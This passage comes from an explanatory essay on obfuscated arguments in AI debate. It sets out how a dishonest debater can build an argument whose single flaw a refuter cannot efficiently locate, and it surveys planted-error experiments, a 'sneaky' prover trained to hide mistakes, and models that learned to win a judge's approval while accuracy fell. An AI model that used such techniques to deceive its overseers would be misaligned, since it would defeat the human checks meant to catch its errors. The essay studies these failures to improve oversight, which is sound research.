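2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help to support the answer even if it is false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
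5. Defend whichever of these two claims the refuter disputes in the same way.

The bridge's builder could begin with the subclaim that the 512 welds on the north side are sound, and the claim that if they are, the bridge can carry the lorries. Since only one weld is weak, exactly one of these claims is false, and each is equally likely to be. The next subclaim is about 256 of the north side's welds if the refuter disputes the first claim, or 256 of the south side's if the refuter disputes the second. After ten subclaims, the dispute is about a single weld, and a refuter who guessed every time has a one in 1,024 chance of having reached the weak one. An honest debater could defend a sound bridge in the same way.

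These subclaims are easy to produce because the welds are interchangeable. The builder only has to halve a group each time, which might take a minute. Claims about the effect of a medicine or the meaning of a contract don't divide so neatly, so the builder has to think of possible subclaims, estimate how likely each is to be true, and discard those that the refuter could easily settle. If it takes five minutes to assess each candidate, and one in ten is suitable, finding ten subclaims takes more than eight hours.

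The times in the table are guesses, because Barnes and Christiano don't give any. The table uses them to estimate the time ratio when a full argument would end in 1,024 claims and the refuter spends ten minutes checking each one, which takes about 171 hours in total.

| What the builder has to write | Interchangeable parts, 1 minute per subclaim | Other subjects, 50 minutes per subclaim |
|---|---|---|
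| Only the disputed branch, 10 subclaims | 10 minutes, ratio about 1,000 | 8 hours, ratio about 20 |
| The whole argument, 1,023 subclaims | 17 hours, ratio about 10 | 850 hours, ratio about 0.2 |

The builder's advantage therefore depends heavily on leaving most of the argument unwritten. The advantage is also limited in the bridge example because the bridge has only 1,024 welds, whereas the builder can make the range of a number's possible factors as large as they like.

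The recipe also requires the refuter to know almost nothing about where the flaw is. An engineer who knows which welds tend to fail first might pick the right half 70% of the time, which would give them a 2.8% chance of reaching the weak weld, 29 times a guesser's chance. An engineer who is right 90% of the time would succeed in 35% of debates. The builder can make an occasional mistake, since one subclaim that the refuter can judge correctly only raises a guesser's chance from one in 1,024 to one in 512. But for most of the subclaims, this particular refuter's chance of picking the right half has to be close to 50%.

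Having several flaws hurts the builder too. If 100 of the welds are weak, a refuter who guesses will end at a weak one about 10% of the time.

The subclaims must also be independent. If all ten depend on the same three unsettled facts, there are only eight possibilities, and a refuter who can settle those facts has nothing left to guess. Li and colleagues' proof that the judge needs about ρ^*d* questions assumes that the questions at the ends of the branches are all different. They point out that if the questions are all the same, one answer settles the whole argument.

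Connections of this kind are one reason to take seriously Barnes's 2025 doubt that the recipe works for arbitrary claims. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had raised a similar doubt, noting that the builder has to spread the probability of an error over many claims. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, perhaps in ways that people can recognise in advance. The commenter suggested testing this by trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test, and also suspected that a lie about most subjects would soon lead to contradictions.

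One of the article's writers replied that weak obfuscated arguments are probably common. A debater asked for the best bridge design can offer the best one found so far while knowing that more work might produce a better one. But a refuter with more time can usually find an improvement and show it to the judge. Factoring, by contrast, has a very wide gap between finding nothing and finding a factor. The writer thought researchers would need to show that such gaps occur only alongside extra structure that a debate protocol could exploit.

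The gap between the effort of making a false claim and the effort of refuting it is much narrower for the bridge. A refuter who finds rust on one weld has learned something about the welds near it, whereas someone who has tried the first billion possible factors of RSA-2048 is hardly any closer to the answer. I think the recipe is most likely to work on subjects where partial progress is rare, and that on other subjects it will usually take the builder much more work.

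### Honest arguments that lack a short proof

A judge can defeat a false claim about a hidden bit by demanding a witness, because an honest claimant would have one. Honest arguments about other subjects can be long and can depend on every step being right.

Barnes and Christiano wrote partial honest arguments for their physics questions. Each contained about 30 claims, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 60 claims, and the errors were independent, the chance that all 60 were true would be only 55%.

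Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on human judgement at every step and that a single error could overturn. That is good advice for a judge facing an obfuscated argument, but it would also lead the judge to distrust honest arguments of this kind.

The honest debater may not have reached the conclusion through an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down such an argument in a reasonable time. The expert uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and may trust them because of experience rather than proof.

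*Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a language model that has learned English and Klingon from separate collections of text, when nobody speaks both languages. One debater says that the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success", and the other says that it means "minor success". The evidence is faint hints spread across a great many phrases, and to interpret each phrase the debaters have to agree on what its other words mean. The model may not remember the phrases either, just as someone who speaks Spanish can't list all the texts that taught them a word. If the judge demands a short proof, the honest debater won't have one, so the lack of a proof is very little evidence about who is right.

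A rule of thumb creates a similar difficulty. Barnes imagined a debater who has found that physics problems are easier to solve by considering energy than by considering forces. To defend this, the debater could state how well the energy method worked on each half of its training problems and let the opponent dispute one of the two figures. But neither debater has kept the records. If the overall figure is wrong, the opponent can't tell which half contains the error, so even an ordinary claim about experience can lead to an obfuscated argument.

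An expert may notice that such an argument looks odd. Barnes told Filan that a strange argument about mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to someone who knows that energy arguments are usually simpler, but that she would have no such instinct about quantum physics. In replies to comments on the 2020 article, she wrote that an expert's suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge.

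When the debaters can't give a proof, the judge can sometimes ask for a prediction instead. A commenter on Christiano's article proposed that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then pick a random Klingon passage and see which dictionary is more useful for understanding it. Someone objected in reply that doing this many times would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a good translator knows.

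Christiano's own idea was to train a helper model that explains Klingon phrases to a person, who tries to predict the next word in a Klingon text. Developers would reward the helper for accurate predictions, and the person could later use its explanations to judge translations. Another commenter noticed that the helper could cheat by telling the person the next word. Christiano described the scheme as a "vague hope" rather than a concrete proposal.

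## Experiments with people and language models

The times in the bridge example were guesses, because hardly anyone has measured both how long it takes to make a false argument and how long it takes to find the flaw. Researchers have more often measured part of this, by planting flaws and counting the ones that people or language models find.

### Debates about physics problems

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019. Two debaters who knew physics well argued in front of a judge who knew much less. One defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. Most of the questions the researchers settled on came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls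 or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater fills exactly the space that the ice took up below the surface.

The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-text debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, or broke the problem down misleadingly and then made claims that were each true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the other side's framing than when they presented their own.

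Stricter rules dealt with most of these tactics, and by 2020 the main remaining problem was the obfuscated argument. By then, Barnes and Christiano were recruiting judges online and screening them for careful readers who still needed the debaters' help. A judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest arguments about three problems, involving icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree of subquestions with dishonest answers. They saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look over every subquestion. At each early split, it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

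The honest arguments they wrote for comparison were also long. One about icebergs had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to put to the judge. The debaters barely disagreed about the claims at the ends of the branches, and their widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. A judge who sides with the debater whose figure is closer to their own estimate would have to be more than 98% sure of a claim to favour 100% over 96%. Narrower gaps require even more confidence, which is consistent with their figure of 99%.

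The honest iceberg argument also had a weak point. Its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support one of the claims, and expected the honest debater to lose if the judge examined that claim.

This is thin evidence that obfuscated arguments work. Barnes and Christiano mention "many debates" but don't say how many, how often the dishonest side won, or how long either side worked, so readers can't calculate the ratio of one side's effort to the other's. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project, and that the group had written some of these arguments and "eyeballed them". When a reader of the 2020 article asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The judgement that the flaws were hard to find therefore came mostly from the people who had built the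 arguments.

### Errors planted in medical papers

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, tested refuters on a much larger scale. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 of the journal's reviewers took part, knowing the papers were part of a study. Some attended a one-day workshop after reviewing the first paper, some received a self-teaching package, and the rest got no training.

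*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper they reviewed. In the second paper, reviewers with either kind of training found about three, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

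An earlier trial at the same journal had a similar result. Researchers planted eight errors in a paper, and 221 reviewers sent back reports. The median reviewer found two of the errors, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

Most reviewers still reached the right verdict. Among those with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found only about two of its nine major errors. Two serious errors are enough to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejection.

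A builder who plants nine major errors is therefore easy to catch, but one who plants a single error is much more likely to go undetected. If every major error were equally hard to find, each reviewer would have a 29% chance of noticing any particular one. A paper with one error would get past a single reviewer 71% of the time and past three independent reviewers 36% of the time. A 95% chance of catching the error would require nine reviewers.

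*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which compares such trials, reports that the untrained reviewers spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a paper, so nine of them would spend about 16 hours in total. Schroter and colleagues don't report how long it took to plant the errors, but if one error took ten minutes, the nine reviewers would spend about 100 times as long.

Some errors were easier to find than others. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed that the randomisation was biased, so they must have found some of the other errors much less than 29% of the time. A builder who knew which errors reviewers tend to miss could plant only those and get a higher ratio.

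### Errors planted by language models

The *BMJ* figures may underestimate what a determined refuter can find, because the journal asked for ordinary reviews. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 found planted errors better when asked to look for errors than when asked for a general review. In the *FLAWS* experiment, language models both planted the errors and searched for them.

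Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. They had two models, GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, list each paper's main claims and plant an error to undermine each claim. They told the models to make each error a serious conceptual mistake that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone.

To make the test difficult, the researchers removed errors that were easy to find. They showed each error to a fresh copy of the model that had planted it and asked whether it was too easy. If the copy answered no, they gave the altered paper to another fresh copy, told it that the paper contained an error that broke one of its claims, and asked it to locate the error.

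| Stage | Errors by GPT 5 | Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The model planted | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| A copy did not call too easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| Xi and colleagues could insert and test | 1,358 | 2,971 |
| A fresh copy failed to locate | 632 | 1,560 |

These counts are relevant to AI debate, where the refuter may be a copy of the builder. The fresh copy located 53% of the GPT 5 errors it was tested on and 47% of the Gemini errors. If GPT 5's copy would also have located every error that it labelled too easy, its total would be about 93%. A builder using GPT 5 would then have had to plant about 14 errors for each one the copy missed.

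The final test used 713 of the surviving errors, each in a different altered paper. Five models could each name up to ten suspicious passages per paper, starting with the most suspicious. GPT 5 did best, with a correct first choice in 9% of papers and at least one correct choice in 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with at least one correct choice in 20%. A few of the misses may not be real failures, because human checkers judged 8 of 118 sampled errors not to be valid scientific errors.

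These percentages apply only to errors that had already escaped one search, so they are much lower than the rates for planted errors in general. All five models date from 2025 and have been replaced by much stronger ones, but stronger models may also be better at planting errors. GPT 5 located 44% of Gemini's surviving errors and only 31% of its own, and the other four models also did worse on GPT 5's errors. Part of this difference may come from the filter, since GPT 5 discarded far more errors as too easy.

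Xi and colleagues don't report how much computation each side used, but the number of attempts gives a rough idea. GPT 5 located 31% of its own surviving errors when it searched again, with ten choices and slightly more lenient scoring. If further searches each had the same independent chance of success, eight would find about 95% of the errors. The builder needs about 14 attempts to produce an error of this kind, plus the work of testing them on a copy. Finding an error would then take roughly as much computation as producing one, or less, not counting the time someone would need to check up to 80 suspicious passages.

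The true ratio is probably higher, because some errors will survive many more searches than others. The builder also started from a real paper and didn't have to write a convincing argument from nothing. Even so, a refuter who can search the whole paper with a few more model runs has a far easier task than one who must invert a hash.

### Flaws in programs and medical answers

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled flawed solutions to problems in several subjects and measured how well experts and models identified the flaws. The experts' success depended heavily on the subject.

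Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 add subtle bugs to working programs, and kept 325 in which GPT-4 then failed to notice a problem. Human programmers recognised about 98% of the buggy programs. They also had to supply a witness, an input on which the program fails.

Clinicians had a harder time finding flaws in GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. Recchia and colleagues chose most of the questions because the model had got them wrong. These errors arose naturally, so the builder didn't intend to hide them and presumably didn't know where they were. The clinicians could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. A clinician working alone recognised only 44% of the flawed answers as flawed, and described the same problem as the reference annotation in 34% of the cases graded for this.

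A language model can write an answer of this kind in less than a minute, so the clinicians probably took at least 29 times as long as the model. Most of that gap arises because the refuter was a person. Recchia and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2025, and almost all of them did better than the clinician at both tasks. These models also work in seconds or minutes.

The experiments also show that recognising a flawed solution and finding its flaw are separate skills. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as two stronger models at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but much worse at identifying the error. But low scores for finding flaws can be partly due to disagreement about where a flaw is. When Recchia and colleagues gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question, it identified the same first error as the flawed solution's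 author only 74% of the time.

Knowing that a conclusion is false seems to help people find the flaw. Recchia and colleagues asked programmers to criticise written explanations of whether a program worked. The programmers' criticisms matched the reference criticism 60% of the time when the explanation's verdict was wrong, but only 26% of the time when the verdict was right and the reasoning was bad. A refuter in a debate usually also knows that the conclusion is false, but this helps little against an obfuscated argument.

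People trying to refute a claim can also get help from a model. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people who read model-written criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone.

### Models trained to persuade

GPT 5 and Gemini planted sophisticated errors when instructed to, but nobody had trained them to hide errors from a refuter. Kirchner and others trained a builder to do this in 2024. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a "sneaky" prover learned to write convincing but wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct ones, and a weaker model, the verifier, learned to tell them apart. This training made the solutions easier to check but modestly less accurate.

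A grade-school solution is only a few lines long, so a verifier can read every step. The sneaky prover could make a single step misleading, but it could not hide a flaw among thousands of correct steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasive errors than about obfuscated arguments.

Models can also learn to write convincing wrong answers when nobody intends it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on maths problems with a second model as the judge. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the share of correct answers rose only briefly and then fell. When the researchers trained models to debate each other in front of the judge, accuracy rose along with the scores. Zhou (2026) reports a related failure in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in models that learn from their own verdicts on answers without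 a correct answer to compare against.

Both results concern what a judge believes. An argument can fool a judge even if a competent refuter would find its flaw immediately. Debate helped judges in the DeepMind experiment, which suggests that many of the flaws there were this easy to find.

Training can also fail to produce the strategies that theorists expect. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents to play prover–estimator games. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, or settled into play that conveyed no useful information.

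### Why later debate experiments could miss the problem

To measure how hard an obfuscated argument is to refute, an experiment needs a builder who is good at hiding flaws but doesn't know where the flaw in this argument is. It also has to record how much work both sides do. No experiment so far seems to meet all these requirements.

| Experiment | Did the builder know where the flaw was? | Was the builder trained to hide it? | Cost ratio |
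|---|---|---|---|
| Physics debates (Barnes and Christiano) | No | No, but the builders tried to | Cannot be calculated |
| Errors in medical papers (Schroter and colleagues) | Yes | No | About 100, if planting an error takes ten minutes |
| Errors in machine-learning papers (Xi and colleagues) | Yes | No, but the instructions asked for subtlety | Very roughly one, counting attempts |
| Wrong medical answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Presumably not | No | At least 29 in time, with a human refuter |
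| Sneaky prover (Kirchner and others) | Unclear | Yes | No figures known |

Irving made a similar complaint in 2025, in the comments under his and Brown-Cohen's summary of prover-estimator debate. He wrote that later experiments on supervising AI systems had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and that as a result too little experimental work had gone into the details.

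Barnes replied that she preferred experiments with well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate. She wanted researchers to ask whether the judge gets the right answer very reliably. If they ask only whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

A high standard can take fewer debates to test. A judge who is right only 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 29 debates right in a row, so such a run would be good evidence that a protocol meets the 2019 target. Showing 99% reliability the same way takes about 300 debates.

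Shallow debates are a poor test of obfuscated arguments, which need many steps to hide a flaw. A refuter who guesses which half contains the flaw in each round will still find it a quarter of the time after two rounds, but only one time in 1,024 after the ten rounds of the bridge example. Honest debaters could therefore usually win in an experiment with two or three rounds, but that would be very weak evidence about longer arguments.

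More recent experiments have mostly tested when debate helps a judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debates about code, logic and mathematics with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one model, which may be arguing for a wrong answer. Debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates on 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some judges began with a true view of the topic and others with a false one. Debate led human judges to correct their views, but it didn't have this effect on weaker models.

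When a judge reaches the wrong verdict, researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether the refuter failed to find the flaw or failed to convince the judge. Recchia and colleagues point out that most experiments record only whether the verdict was right, and they built their collection partly so that researchers could check whether debaters identify the real errors. But its flawed solutions don't come from builders trained to evade detection, and Recchia and colleagues suggest adding such examples.

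Irving said in 2025 that he and his colleagues hoped to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments directly, and to run more debates with human participants. No such dataset appears to have been published by December 2026.

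## Cases from finance and mathematics

Outside experiments, there is seldom a record of how much work went into making a false claim and how much went into refuting it, but some estimates are possible in finance and mathematics. Theorists have worked out what a dishonest seller of financial products could hide from buyers, and the dates on published proofs show how long some errors lasted.

### Hiding bad mortgages

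A financial derivative is a contract whose value depends on other assets, such as mortgages. After the 2008 financial crisis, Arora, Barak and colleagues modelled a seller who knows which assets are bad and decides how to package them (*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, 2012, first presented in 2010).

Suppose a bank has 400,000 mortgages in 4,000 classes of 100, such as similar loans in one area. It packages them into 1,000 derivatives, each with 400 mortgages from different classes. To keep the model simple, every ordinary mortgage has a 50% chance of defaulting. A derivative pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 of its mortgages default. On average 200 default, with a standard deviation of 10, so about one derivative in a thousand fails to pay.

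Now suppose 160 of the classes are "lemons", whose mortgages always default, and only the bank knows which ones. If the bank assigns the mortgages at random, each derivative gets about 16 lemons, and its chance of failing rises to about 1%. But the bank can instead put 120 lemons in each of a few derivatives. Each of these will have 260 defaults on average and will almost certainly fail, though it looks like the rest and sells for the same price. Arora and colleagues call this a booby trap. The number of lemons needed grows only with the square root of the pool's size, so 600 would be enough for a pool of 10,000.

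The bank is the builder, and it falsely claims that it distributed the mortgages at random. To refute the claim, a buyer can make a graph with an edge between each derivative and every class it draws on. The trap is a dense subgraph, a group of derivatives and classes with far more edges between them than chance would produce. Only a buyer with unlimited computing power could check every set of 160 classes, because there are about 10^290 of them.

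The model assumes that, for suitable sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a graph with a planted trap from a random one. This assumption is related to the planted clique conjecture, and neither has been proved.

### What the trap costs

Arora and colleagues measure the damage as a "lemon cost", the value a portfolio loses when it contains the largest possible number of lemons and the seller places them as profitably as possible. They write *n* for the number of lemon classes a buyer expects on average, which is half the maximum. The table applies their formulas to the example, ignoring constant factors.

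| What the bank sells | Lemon cost if buyers have unlimited computation | Lemon cost if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| The mortgages themselves | *n* | *n* |
| Derivatives that pay all or nothing | 0.2*n* | 2*n* |
| Derivatives whose payment falls gradually after the threshold | 0.01*n* | 0.1*n* |
| One all-or-nothing derivative built from many others | Close to 0 | Nearly the whole payment |

Limited computation multiplies the lemon cost by ten for both kinds of simple derivative. Buyers of the gradual kind are still better off than if they had bought the mortgages directly. The all-or-nothing kind does more damage because a modest number of extra defaults wipes out the entire payment. Similarly, a few errors can overturn the conclusion of an unstable argument in debate.

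Honest sellers lose money too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will pay less. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who needs cash and so values assets at only 90% of what they are worth to buyers. By selling the assets directly, the seller loses 6.23% of what they would be worth without lemons. By selling derivatives, the seller loses 2.34% if buyers can check for traps and 8.54% if they can't, which is close to the 9% loss from selling nothing. The figures for derivatives depend on price ranges that Arora and colleagues chose for illustration.

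### How far the model applies to real markets

This model of a market is not evidence that any seller planted such a trap. Boaz Barak acknowledged in a comment under *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a summary from CITP, a Princeton research centre, that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied the derivatives people actually trade. Their shorter article with the same title mentions a Goldman Sachs product called Abacus. The US regulator alleged that Goldman and an investor who was betting against mortgages worked together to choose particularly bad ones for this product, which doesn't require a hidden dense subgraph.

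Historical data may not reveal tampering either. Sellers' trades weren't fully public, and in some versions of the model buyers can't prove tampering even after they lose money. Suppose default rates range from 20% to 80% in ordinary classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes. Half the ordinary classes then look like lemons even after all the defaults are known.

Another commenter, Keith Irwin, objected that buyers might only need an approximate price. An approximate price wouldn't help if the hardness assumption holds, because any efficient pricing method would give nearly the same answer for honest and booby-trapped portfolios. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* relays Mike Trick's objection that computers can often solve NP-hard problems, and replies that the model's assumption isn't about the worst case.

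Irwin's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that nobody had calculated how long the check would take for derivatives of realistic size. Arora and colleagues describe one test that counts the classes each pair of derivatives has in common. In the example, two honestly filled derivatives share about 40 classes and almost never more than 70, whereas two booby-trapped ones share about 110. A computer could compare all 499,500 pairs in seconds, so this trap would fail.

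The trap is harder to detect in a market with 100 times as many classes and derivatives. Two trapped derivatives then share about one class on average, compared with 0.4 for two honestly built ones, so the buyer has to combine faint evidence from many pairs. Arora and colleagues give a condition under which the trap escapes detection by methods that combine evidence this way. Taken at face value, the condition limits the trap to roughly 100 of the 100,000 derivatives, while about 1,000 would fail anyway if the lemons were distributed at random. At these sizes, the constant factors that the table ignores remove most of the trap's effect.

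### Designs that leave nowhere to hide

Buyers can also avoid the search by insisting on a different design. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) proposes that sellers use a fixed, public graph that provably has no dense subgraphs. The seller still decides which asset goes in which position, but the buyer only has to check that the portfolio matches the public graph.

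The graph is an expander, so any small group of assets is spread over many different derivatives. Suppose each asset appears in 20 derivatives, and any small group reaches at least 19 different derivatives per asset. Then at least 90% of the group's appearances are in derivatives that contain no other member of the group. Wherever the seller puts the lemons, few of them can end up in the same derivative. This guarantee holds only if there are fewer lemon appearances than derivatives, so it wouldn't cover the example above, where each derivative contains 16 lemons on average.

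Random packaging is another option, but the seller must not control the randomness. Zuckerman points out that if the seller derives the packaging from a hash of the current time, they can try many different times and keep the most profitable result. A commenter on CITP's summary suggested letting the buyer choose the assets, or having both sides generate the random numbers together. Arora and colleagues also considered heavy fines for any dense subgraph found later, but sellers often package assets under other constraints and may not know whether they have created one by accident.

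### Proofs with unnoticed flaws

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours on any flat map. Mathematicians accepted this proof of the four-colour theorem until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890.

Kempe removed a region with at most five neighbours, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping the two colours throughout a connected chain of, say, red and green regions. With five neighbours he sometimes needed to swap two chains. Either swap works alone, but Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which the first swap alters the second chain, so doing both gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

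Kempe didn't know about the flaw, and his conclusion was true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four color theorem with a computer in 1976. Kempe's readers therefore couldn't infer a mistake from a false conclusion, as the refuter of an obfuscated argument can.

Some accepted theorems were false. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a proof of a theorem about powers, and George Whaples published another in 1942. The theorem implies that a whole number is an eighth power if, for all but finitely many primes, it leaves the same remainder as some eighth power on division by that prime. In 1948 Shianghao Wang found that 16 is a counterexample. Its eighth root, √2, is irrational, yet 16 meets this condition for every odd prime. For example, 16 and 3^8 = 6,561 both leave remainder 2 on division by 7.

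The refutation is short, because

*x*^8 − 16 = (*x*² − 2)(*x*² + 2)(*x*² + 2*x* + 2)(*x*² − 2*x* + 2).

For any odd prime, at least one of 2, −2 and −1 leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by that prime, and each case makes one of the factors divisible by the prime. A mathematician can check this in minutes, but it took 15 years for anyone to find it.

The 11 years between Kempe's false proof of the four colour theorem and Heawood's refutation don't measure how much work the refutation took, because most mathematicians weren't looking for a mistake. No record seems to give the hours that Kempe or Heawood worked. If each spent a month, refuting the proof took about as much work as writing it. If 50 other mathematicians had also each spent two working days on Kempe's paper without noticing the flaw, the ratio of work would be about six to one. These guesses are far below the ratios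 in cryptography. Cases like this are also unusual, since errors that a colleague finds within a week don't become famous.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematician can avoid relying on such readers by writing the proof in a formal language like Lean. A formal proof breaks the argument into steps small enough for a program to check against fixed rules. Someone who tried to write Kempe's proof this way would get stuck at the double swap, because they would have to prove that the first swap leaves the second chain intact.

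Formal proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI systems now write them quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November the company could formalise it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and in the process found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

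A new result can now get a formal proof almost immediately. In 1991, Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's models proved the conjecture on 18 October 2026 and completed the Lean version the next day. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

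This makes it practical to demand a witness for many more claims. The builder has to supply the formal proof, and the judge only has to run the checker. A proof of a false statement can't pass unless the checker has a bug or the proof relies on a false assumption. If the builder supplies only an ordinary proof, the refuter has to formalise it. If the refuter gets stuck, that doesn't show the proof is wrong, because the missing step may be true but hard to prove.

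Many new results still lack formal proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of them came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If an expert took a week to check an informal proof, at a cost of $4,000, checking it would cost 4 to 40 times as much as producing it. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

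At that rate, the lack of a formal proof is only weak evidence against a result. It should lower a judge's estimate that the result is correct from 50% to no less than about 37%. As formalising takes less work, more honest claimants will supply formal proofs, and a missing one will be stronger evidence against a claim.

### What the checker leaves to people

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. An author who chooses the wrong kind of number can therefore make a claim involving subtraction easier to prove, or turn it into a different claim. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

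Checking that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean usually takes much less work than checking its proof, but the difference depends on the subject. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2, and a reader can compare that with one line of Lean. A statement about waves or curved spaces relies on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change the statement's meaning.

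A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist. A reader who sees only that "Lean accepted the proof" could easily assume that Lean checked both results.

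Claims about the world are even harder to check, because their premises come from observation. Lean could check a proof that a bridge will carry 40-tonne lorries if all its welds have a certain strength, but an inspector would still have to test the welds. A formal proof that Zuckerman's graph has no dense subgraph would reassure a buyer about how the bank packaged its mortgages, but the buyer would still need to find out how many borrowers are likely to default.
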